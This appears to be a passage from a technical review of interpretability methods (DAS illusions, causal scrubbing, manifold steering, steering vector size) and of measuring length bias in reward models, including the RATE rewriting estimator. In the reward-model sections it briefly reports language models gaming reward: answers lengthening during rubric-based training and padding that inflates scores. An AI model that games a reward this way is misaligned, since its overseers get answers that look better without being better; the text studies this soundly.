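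Makelov and colleagues argue that DAS can find a direction that controls a network's output even though the network doesn't normally use it. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so the network normally copies x using only the third.

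Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Copying the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the inputs appears in the first number, and the patch transfers half of it to the second, which the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

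Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave some milk to", the model can fill in "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name, here John, was introduced first or second. They used DAS to look for this information in two places. One was an MLP, a block of 3,072 units that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. The other was the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads and adds to.

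At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP have no effect on what it passes on. For each direction that DAS found, the researchers removed the part they judged to be disconnected from the output and patched again. They also patched the whole component. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and how often the model switched to the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappeared on average.

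| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that DAS found a real mechanism in the residual stream but created one in the MLP.

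They found a similar pattern when they made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, change its answer about where a landmark is. This helps explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. A successful edit shows that the layer can influence the answer, but not that the layer stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several developers of DAS reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reveal how a network spreads information over many units, and they object that the test for disconnected parts can reject a direction everyone considers faithful.

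Their example is the third number in the copying network. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so raising the third by 2 and lowering the second by 1 has no effect. The supposedly faithful direction of the third number, (0, 0, 1), is therefore partly disconnected by the definition Makelov and colleagues use for GPT-2. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

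That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to a length of 1, as the usual patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling, so neither version of the test distinguishes it from the third number, at least in this network.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in the copying network. If we describe its hidden state with different axes, the illusory direction takes the place of the faithful one. They argue that real networks offer better grounds for choosing axes, because components such as MLPs do different jobs and it makes little sense to mix their activity.

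Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The model gets about 92% of the original sentences right, but patching the MLP direction switches only 4.2% of its answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a large reduction in preference can mean very little, since if the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a patch that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

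Two results besides the disputed test also suggest that the MLP plays no part in the task. Replacing the whole MLP has almost no effect, and DAS finds an even stronger direction after researchers replace the MLP's weights with random numbers. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two meaningful parts that cancel out, which a patch along one direction would separate. They consider this unlikely because, by their argument, almost every MLP between two components that exchange information should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

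The two sides disagree more about what counts as the network's own mechanism than about what the patch does. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Liu and Chen provide some evidence on how often DAS goes wrong. In the task about "he" and "she", they trained DAS on models with added pathways that pushed units beyond their usual range. Between 81% and 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. DAS keeps any direction that produces the right answer, so it will use a hidden pathway if that is the easiest way to produce it.

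In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on individual units being outside their usual range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a subject-verb agreement task when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures could be too low, because the check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

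### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses a linear conversion between a network's states and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens when the conversion, or *alignment map*, can be as complicated as we like. They prove that some map will then make any network appear to implement any algorithm for its task, with a perfect IIA. The proof makes five assumptions:

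- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough structure to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because a flexible map can identify the input from the network's state if every input produces a distinct state. When the researcher swaps a variable, the map can convert the new combination into whatever state makes the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The proof already uses only values that real inputs could produce for each variable, so requiring such values doesn't prevent the problem.

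Experiments show that training can find such maps even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the task about Mary and John with language models whose weights were still random, and a non-linear map reached an IIA of 100%. It also aligned the algorithm with untrained versions of two small models that never learn the task.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger model at several points during training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most flexible map had an IIA close to 100% at every point, including before training. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that impression, and even a linear map sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy. Restricting DAS to linear maps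 also assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and other researchers have found concepts that seem to be stored nonlinearly.

Testing on new material helps. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which suggests it had memorised details of the training examples. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of the landmark experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. But success on new sentences doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, since the same pathway could work for all of them. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its effect on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

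### Resampling activity from real inputs

Another approach is to replace a component's activity only with its activity on other inputs that should make no difference if the researcher's hypothesis is true. *Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research published in 2022, works this way. If a component represents only the animal in a photo, replacing its activity with its activity on another photo of the same animal should not hurt the network's performance, even if the background is different. If performance drops, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

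This test doesn't work when the animal and the background always go together. Suppose every photo of a cow shows it on grass, and no other photo shows grass. One researcher thinks the component represents cows, and another thinks it represents grass. Any replacement photo with a cow also has grass, so the network performs equally well under both hypotheses, and both pass the test. To tell which is right, we would need a photo of a cow without grass or grass without a cow.

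If separate components represent the cow and the grass, we can take their activity from different photos. Each component is then in a natural state, but the combination may not be. This may be why Liu and Chen describe causal scrubbing as a way to keep tests close to natural activity, while Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately create unnatural states. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* examines three tests of this kind and shows that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

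We could separate cows from grass by photographing a cow on a beach, but sometimes no new input can separate two variables. Suppose a network labels round numbers, and one component signals that a number ends in zero while another signals that it is even. We want to know whether the "even" signal affects the label of a number that ends in zero. A natural test would need an odd number that ends in zero, which doesn't exist. We can copy the "odd" signal from a run on 7 into a run on 20, but the network never produces "odd" and "ends in zero" together by itself. If the label changes, we still have to find out whether the network normally uses the signal or the patch has activated a dormant pathway.

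## Can interventions be kept to states the network really visits?

A patch that takes a network outside its natural states may work through a hidden pathway. Researchers have tried to detect such patches, to train methods that produce fewer of them, and to move a network's state only along paths it normally follows. All of these remedies have a limitation, because if two features always move together in natural states, any change that separates them takes the network outside those states.

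### Measuring how unusual a state is

Suppose two features of a network's activity each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average state, but the first is common and the second is very rare. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for the correlation:

D = √[(**a** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**)],

where **a** is the state we are checking, **μ** is the average natural state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. D is 1.0 for (1, 1) and 4.5 for (1, −1).

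*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models that includes this check. The library fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's activity on ordinary inputs and flags a patch if D is above 2. It labels a flagged patch "harmless" if it changes the reward by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers being compared, and "pernicious" otherwise. If more than 30% of the patched components are pernicious, it marks the whole result as unreliable.

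A limit on D also limits how far we can separate two features. The table shows how many standard deviations we can move from the average state before D exceeds 2.

| Correlation | Moving one feature, other fixed | Moving both equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

At a correlation of 0.99, we can still make large changes to both features together, but only tiny changes to one of them.

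The threshold of 2 suits a state with very few features, because D grows with the number of features. In one of the reward models Nadaf tested, a layer's state has 4,096 numbers. If these are normally distributed, D is about 64 for a typical natural state, so without some rescaling the check would flag nearly everything.

A Gaussian fit also assumes that natural states form a single cloud, densest in the middle. Suppose a network's states for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. D is then 1.4 for each day and 0 for the centre of the circle, so the centre counts as more normal than any real state, even though no real state lies near it.

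The labels have problems too. A patch that barely changes the reward for one pair of answers may change it a lot for another, and a large effect may simply mean that the patched component is important. Nadaf calls the method "a partial mitigation, not a solution". Liu and Chen found that distance alone can't settle the question either.

Grant and colleagues describe a check that handles curves better and tests the effect of the unnatural part directly:

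1. Find the natural states closest to the patched state, and fit a flat surface to them.
2. Move the patched state to the nearest point on that surface, and call the difference **v**.
3. Add **v** to many natural states. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, classify **v** as harmless.

Both patched states fail this check in their small network with classes A and B. Adding **v** to A1 raises its score from 0.25 to 0.5 in each case, even though patched B2 relied on a unit that A1 normally activates. The check can also miss a dormant change if none of the natural states tested reveals it.

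Once we have found an unnatural state, we could move it back towards natural ones. Liu and Chen cite work by Grace Luo and colleagues, who trained a generative model on a network's activity to make this correction for steered states. But the correction can also change the feature we meant to hold fixed. Suppose two features are always equal in natural states, and we patch only the first, changing the state from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The nearest natural state is (2, 2), so moving there changes the second feature from 1 to 2.

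### Training patches to look natural

The training penalty that Grant and colleagues add to distributed alignment search (DAS) is called the *counterfactual latent loss*. Suppose a patch takes "red" from one input and "square" from another. They collect the network's natural states for inputs that show red squares, and average them to get a reference state, **h**_CL. If **ĥ** is the patched state, the penalty is

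L_CL = ½ ‖**ĥ** − **h**_CL‖² − ½ cos(**ĥ**, **h**_CL).

The first term grows with the distance between the two states, and the second rewards them for pointing in the same direction. Training then minimises

L_total = ε L_CL + L_DAS,

where L_DAS penalises wrong answers and ε sets the weight of the new penalty. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

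They also built an artificial test with known features. Each state had two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. One feature had two possible values and the other had five, making ten classes, which a small network learned to tell apart. They trained one version of DAS only to produce the right answers, and another only to minimise the penalty, which they now calculated separately for each feature.

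The penalty reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) barely changed, from 0.997 to 0.9988. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the penalty brought patched states much closer to natural ones.

The penalty also made DAS more accurate on new classes when the researchers trained it on four classes and tested it on four others. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.1 in the earth mover's distance was associated with a drop of 3.4 percentage points in accuracy on the new classes, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. The runs used three different training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of this relationship.

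Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the feature-by-feature version only in simple settings. The penalty reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and they have no general method for telling the two apart. The reference state can also be misleading, because an average of natural states may not behave like a natural state, as with A1 and A2.

The method also needs natural examples of the combination that a patch is meant to create. The dataset for the language model contained few, so the researchers generated more. They could not have done this if the combination could never occur. If every square is red, for example, there are no natural states of blue squares to average.

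### Following a curve instead of a straight line

*Steering* changes a network's behaviour by adding a list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to its activity. The vector is often the one used in mean-difference patching, so steering moves the state along a straight line from one class towards the other. If the natural states between the classes lie on a curve, steering moves the state off that curve.

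In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers then tried to raise the mean of the predictions from 300 to 500 while keeping their standard deviation at 100.

The researchers first moved the state in a straight line, adding half the difference between the average states for means of 300 and 700. By the time the mean reached 500, the predictions had become much too spread out. Moving the state instead along a curve fitted through the average states for means from 300 to 700 largely preserved the spread. The curve worked better because it came from examples in which the mean varied and the spread did not.

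Which states count as natural also depends on the inputs. When the mean of the numbers in a list suddenly switched from 300 to 700, the model's predictions spread out without any steering and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. Widely spread predictions are therefore unusual after a steady list but normal after a sudden change.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the same idea with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average states for the seven answers lay in order around a loop. The researchers compared straight-line steering with *manifold steering*, which follows a smooth curve fitted through those averages. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or its equivalent in more dimensions.)

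As manifold steering moved the state from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and then Wednesday became the most likely answer. With straight-line steering, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and halfway along some paths, unrelated words became more likely than any single day. This happens because a straight line can leave the region where natural states lie. On a perfect circle, for example, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 radii from the centre, while the natural states are all on the circle itself.

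The researchers added up how far the model's outputs strayed from its natural outputs along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 with manifold steering and 0.93 with a straight line. Across tasks about weekdays, months, letters and ages, the total was 2.8 times as large with straight lines on average. The researchers also searched for internal states that would make the outputs change in a natural order. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, though not exactly.

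Manifold steering can sometimes change one feature while holding another fixed. In one task, the researchers assigned words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and showed the model a long random walk over it. They fitted a two-coordinate surface to the model's states and could then change the model's horizontal position while its vertical position stayed the same. This was possible because every column occurs with every row. If the walk had kept to the diagonal, the natural states would have formed a single curve, and moving along it would have changed both positions.

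Wurgaft and colleagues needed to know in advance how the values of each concept were related, and the concepts appeared directly in the model's answers. They don't know whether the method would work for something like flattery, which has no obvious scale. They also changed only the final outputs and left intermediate steps in a network's reasoning for future work.

Sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's state with a few active features, don't provide a simple way to follow these curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none represented a curve with a small, fixed group of features; many features each covered part of it. For years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Increasing one feature alone would therefore tend to push the state off the curve.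 Bhalla and colleagues suggest this explains earlier failures of single-feature steering, but in their own steering experiments they moved the state between averages.

To find the features that belong to one curve, the researchers looked for features whose activity was related. Two features can be active together because they represent the same concept, or because they represent different concepts that often appear in the same text. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates the direct link between each pair of features, given the activity of all the others. This model grouped features for colours, days and temperatures more clearly than comparing the features' directions did. But such a model still needs some texts in which one concept appears without the other.

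### Steering vectors much larger than natural changes

A steering vector can also take a network far from its natural states if it is too large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the sizes of steering vectors with those of natural changes. They gave a language model prompts containing ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. They also made a shuffled version of each prompt in which the examples had the wrong answers, so "dog" might be paired with "gato" (cat). The natural change is the difference between the model's state at the end of the correct prompt and its state at the end of the shuffled one.

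The researchers tried to make the model do the task on shuffled prompts. Qwen's task was to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama's was to translate into Spanish. As a reference, they replaced the final position's state with the one from the correct prompt, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows how much of this gain other interventions achieved.

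| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector reduced to the size of a natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The usual steering vectors had lengths of 210.80 in Qwen and 20.22 in Llama, which were 77 and 26 times the median natural changes of 2.74 and 0.78. They can't have worked by recreating the natural state at that layer, because the natural state had almost no effect there.

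The natural state may still play a part in the task. Later layers also use the states at earlier positions in the text, which came from the shuffled prompt, so the combination of states across the network was unnatural even though the state at one position was natural.

In Llama, four other vectors of the same length had little effect or made the right answer less likely. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked slightly better than the one built for the past tense, so successful steering there is weak evidence of how the model represents the task. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model, and chose them because steering worked well there.

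### Two features that always move together

Suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, that are equal on every possible input. The table shows four ways the output might depend on them. In all four cases, the output is 1 when both features are 1.

| Output | Both set to 3 | Only h₁ set to 3 | Only h₂ set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| h₂ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| average of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 2 |
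| larger of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every natural intervention changes both features equally, so it can't distinguish the four networks. Setting one feature at a time distinguishes them, but it creates states that never occur. In the last network, either feature is enough to raise the output, and once both are 3, neither one alone is needed to keep it high, so there is no single answer to which feature the network uses.

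When two features are only partly coupled, we can look for a combination that is rare but natural. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a position through a series of moves and write it down after each one. Each position had a visible part, which didn't depend on the order of the moves, and a hidden part with two possible values, which did. Conveniently, both hidden values occurred with every visible part, so the researchers could change one part and hold the other fixed.

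The researchers changed the model's internal record of the hidden value just after the model had written it down, and left the text unchanged. If the model computes from that record, it should apply the next move to the edited position. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same number of dimensions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one answer.

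The edited record disagreed with the text beside it, so the network's overall state was still unnatural. But the model's response followed the task's rule across different moves, which is stronger evidence about its normal computation than a single correct answer. This model was trained to write down its position, so the result doesn't show that other models keep such records.

### Which kind of intervention to use

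Someone who only wants to *control* a network can judge an intervention by its results, including its side effects. A large, unnatural steering vector may be good enough if it produces the intended behaviour in varied contexts. Steering along a curve of natural states can avoid some side effects, but it also changes any feature that is always coupled to the target feature. If a model's politeness always rises with its caution, this kind of steering can't make it more polite without making it more cautious.

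We can change coupled features together to predict how the network will behave on ordinary inputs, since they will also change together in use. Conditional Shapley values likewise describe inputs as they normally occur. But if the coupling might break, as when one greenhouse thermometer fails, we need to test the features separately.

To learn the *mechanism*, we usually have to separate the features and then check that the unnatural state itself isn't causing the effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with other evidence, such as removing a component, patching unrelated states for comparison and testing new prompts. For features that never occur apart, these checks can show how the network responds when we separate them, but not that it responds the same way when they occur together.

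## What does it mean to say that a reward model favours length?

Developers use reward models to train language models to write better answers. Researchers often report that reward models favour long answers, but this can mean several things because longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways.

### Learning a score from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer in each pair someone preferred. The reward model learns to give every answer a score, R. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard method assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

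P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula has no term for length or quality. If people usually choose the longer answer because it is more informative, the reward model can fit their choices by rewarding information, length, or a mixture of the two.

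Longer answers often contain more useful information, as *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) points out, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that users sometimes ask for long answers. Scoring answers against a checklist can also link measured quality to length. In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to whether answers met the criteria that required something to be absent.

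A reward model can exaggerate such a pattern. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preferences, then measured the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same question.

| Preferences | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of length and score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general questions | 55.7% | 0.72 |
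| Answers to technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| Artificial conversations | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The preference data for general questions favoured longer answers the least, but the reward model trained on it showed the strongest correlation between length and score. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs of answers through training and found that the reward models stayed unsure about most of them. When a model was confident, it had usually scored the longer answer higher, even if people had chosen the shorter one.

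Singhal and colleagues also used the reward model for general questions to train a language model, whose average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its average reward rose too, but only 2% of the increase remained when they compared answers of similar length. As they acknowledge, longer answers may be more informative, so we can't tell from these results whether the reward model responds to length itself.

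### Three effects of 200 extra words

Suppose a reward model gives an answer one point for each useful fact and subtracts half a point for every 100 words.

| Answer | Words | Useful facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical short answer | 100 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Typical long answer | 300 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Short answer with padding | 300 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Short answer with useful detail | 300 | 6 | 4.5 |

We could describe the effect of 200 extra words in at least three ways:

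- The *raw difference* between typical long and short answers is +2.
- The effect of *padding* a short answer with no new content is −1.
- The effect of *adding useful detail* to a short answer is +3.

An auditor who compared typical answers would report that this model favours length, although its formula penalises every extra word. The raw difference also depends on the dataset. If typical long answers averaged only 2.5 useful facts, the raw difference would be −0.5 for the same reward model.

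"Make the answer 200 words longer" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, like "raise total cholesterol". The raw difference helps us predict which ordinary answers will get high scores. We measure the effect of padding to learn whether a language model could raise its score by adding filler, and the effect of useful detail to learn whether the reward model encourages informative answers.

Padding can take several forms. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) adds three kinds of text to answers to test a score for how much an answer advances a conversation. The score changed only slightly when the added text repeated the answer's own points or was irrelevant, but rose much more when the text was new and relevant. A score that measured only length would have risen equally in all three cases.

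Human ratings of length may not distinguish padding from useful additions. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements, tell annotators to rate a long response as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so a researcher can't use that rating alone to tell the two apart.

### Why we can't set length directly

The greenhouse program had a separate input for each thermometer, so we could enter any two readings. A reward model has no separate input for length. Someone who wants to make an answer 200 words longer has to choose the words, and which effect we measure depends on the words they choose.

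In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe every edit, however small, as a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording. They recommend comparing its effect with the effect of edits that preserve the meaning, since a model may respond to almost any rewording.

Gui and Veitch dealt with a similar problem by adjusting for other features of existing texts. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model write the missing version of each text, to measure how reward models respond to attributes such as length, sentiment and helpfulness.

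### Rewriting an answer twice

Let W be 1 if an answer is long and 0 if it is short. The simplest method subtracts the average score of the short answers in a dataset from the average score of the long ones. Reber and colleagues call this the *naive* estimate. It includes the effects of everything that correlates with length in that dataset.

Their estimand is instead the *average treatment effect*:

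ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where X is the question, and Y(1) and Y(0) are long and short versions of the same answer that are identical in every other respect. The average for answers that are already long can differ from the average for answers that are short, so the researchers also estimate the two separately.

This estimand leaves the rest of each answer unchanged. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines one that instead averages the effect of an attribute over all possible variations of the rest of the text. The two can differ if, for example, extra length affects the reward more in technical answers than in casual ones.

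A dataset contains only one version of each answer, so we could ask a language model to write the other version and then compare their scores. But the language model may also make unrequested changes. In one test, GPT-4o was asked to change whether a film review started with a vowel. One review started with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words, and a reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The corrected typos are the more likely cause of the 2-point rise, but someone comparing only the scores would attribute it to the new opening.

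RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) removes this bias by rewriting the text again. GPT-4o changed the review's opening back to a vowel and left the typos corrected. The new version also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero.

If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of answer y that gives W the value w, the method calculates the following effect for each answer:

- for a long answer, R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0));
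- for a short answer, R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

In both cases, the method subtracts the score of a short rewrite from the score of a long one, and never uses the original's score. The average of these differences over all the answers estimates the average treatment effect (ATE).

To show when this works, the researchers divide an answer's features into the target W, features Z that rewriting never changes, and features ξ that it may change, such as typos. They make two assumptions:

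- *Rewriting errors don't depend on direction.* After any rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution, whether the rewriter made the answer longer or shorter.
- *The reward is additive.* It equals a part that depends on W and Z plus a part that depends on ξ. Both parts may also depend on the question.

For a long answer, the expected result is then

[R(1, Z) + E R(ξ″)] − [R(0, Z) + E R(ξ′)] = R(1, Z) − R(0, Z),

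where ξ′ and ξ″ are the changeable features after the first and second rewrites. They have the same distribution, so their average contributions cancel. The same argument works for short answers. If rewards are also bounded and the answers are a random sample that includes both long and short ones, RATE is unbiased, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n answers. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so RATE might also work in other cases.

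### Tests with a known answer

The researchers tested RATE in cases where the effect should be close to zero. In film reviews that started with a vowel, they added typos to a growing share of the words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as typos increased, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

They also treated a program that detects positive sentiment as a reward model, since its output shouldn't depend much on length. They selected film reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every long review was positive and every short one was negative. The naive estimate of length's effect rose sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate barely changed.

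In the most extreme of these datasets, no positive review was short, so there was no overlap. RATE still worked because GPT-4o could write a short positive review. The method replaces the overlap condition with assumptions about the rewriter.

Reber and colleagues then examined several leading reward models of the time. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The company NCSOFT had built one of the models to correct biases in another, FsfairX, including a bias towards length. The naive method showed a large improvement over FsfairX, but RATE showed a smaller one and suggested that NCSOFT's model might penalise complexity.

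The researchers conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from the naive method. Long answers did score higher in these datasets, but mostly for reasons other than length as RATE measures it.

The two rewriting methods can also give very different estimates of the effect of length. Reber and colleagues print a random sample of eight answers from an online forum, with scores between about 0.08 and 0.17. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives a positive effect in all eight cases, averaging 0.019. Comparing the two rewrites gives an average of only 0.002, with five positive effects and three negative. Eight answers are too few to estimate the true effect, but they show how much of the apparent benefit of length can come from GPT-4o's other improvements.

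### Changes that don't survive the second rewrite

RATE cancels an unwanted change only if both rewritten versions contain it. Corrected typos usually stay corrected, but if the rewriter adds a fact to make an answer longer, that fact may be the first thing it removes when it shortens the answer again.

Suppose we want to measure the effect of padding in the invented reward model, where the true effect is −1. The short versions have 100 words and the long versions have 300.

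| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 2 facts | Long, 3 facts | Short, 3 facts | 0 | −1 |
| Short, 2 facts | Long, 3 facts | Short, 2 facts | 0 | 0 |
| Long, 5 facts | Short, 2 facts | Long, 2 facts | +2 | −1 |
| Long, 5 facts | Short, 2 facts | Long, 6 facts | +2 | +3 |

RATE gives the right answer when the two rewrites contain the same facts. When they don't, its error depends on the direction of rewriting, so it gives 0 or +3 for the same reward model. The estimate of +3 is the effect of adding useful detail, not the effect of length alone.

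A similar problem arises when unintended changes accumulate across rewrites. If each rewrite corrects only half of the remaining typos, the second rewrite will have fewer typos than the first, and RATE's estimate will include part of the typos' effect on the reward.

The additivity assumption can also fail. Suppose a reward model doesn't penalise typos in short answers but subtracts a point for them in long ones. The effect of lengthening an answer is then one point lower if the answer has typos. If GPT-4o corrects the typos, RATE will measure the effect only for answers without them.

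A second rewrite can't reverse some changes because the first rewrite destroys information. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a helpful answer lists five hit songs. Asked to make it unhelpful, GPT-4o produced only a line introducing some songs from the 2000s. Asked to make that line helpful again, it wrote a friendlier introduction with no songs. The original and the two rewrites scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of helpfulness of 0.043, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives only 0.009. The smaller figure measures the effect of a friendlier introduction. Shortening a detailed answer can also destroy information, and a rewriter asked to lengthen it again can then only pad the text or invent details.

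### "Change nothing else"

To vary length, Reber and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". No model can follow that instruction literally when lengthening an answer, because the added words must mean something. It has to either repeat a point, explain it, embellish it or add a new fact.

In the published examples, GPT-4o's rewrites added different amounts of information. One answer listed "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives. After GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened it, the answer also explained that the drives were smaller than hard disks and suited compact devices. When GPT-4o lengthened a shortened comment about leaving the website Digg, it added that the move had been "quite a journey", which added almost no information.

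The instruction also doesn't specify how much to add or remove. An answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching went from about 70 words to 115 and then to 55, while its score rose from 0.113 to 0.127 and then to 0.138. The single-rewrite estimate of length's effect is positive and RATE's is negative. But the final version is shorter than the original and makes the same point more clearly, so the comparison doesn't isolate length.

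*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and almost the same instruction. It describes lengthening as adding redundant phrases, but its example expands a sentence about the benefits of exercise to recommend 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and mention the hormone cortisol. On average, four reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people preferred it in 33.7%. Because both judged the same texts, this gap shows that the reward models departed from human preferences. But the gap could come from the extra facts or the stiffer style as well as the number of words.

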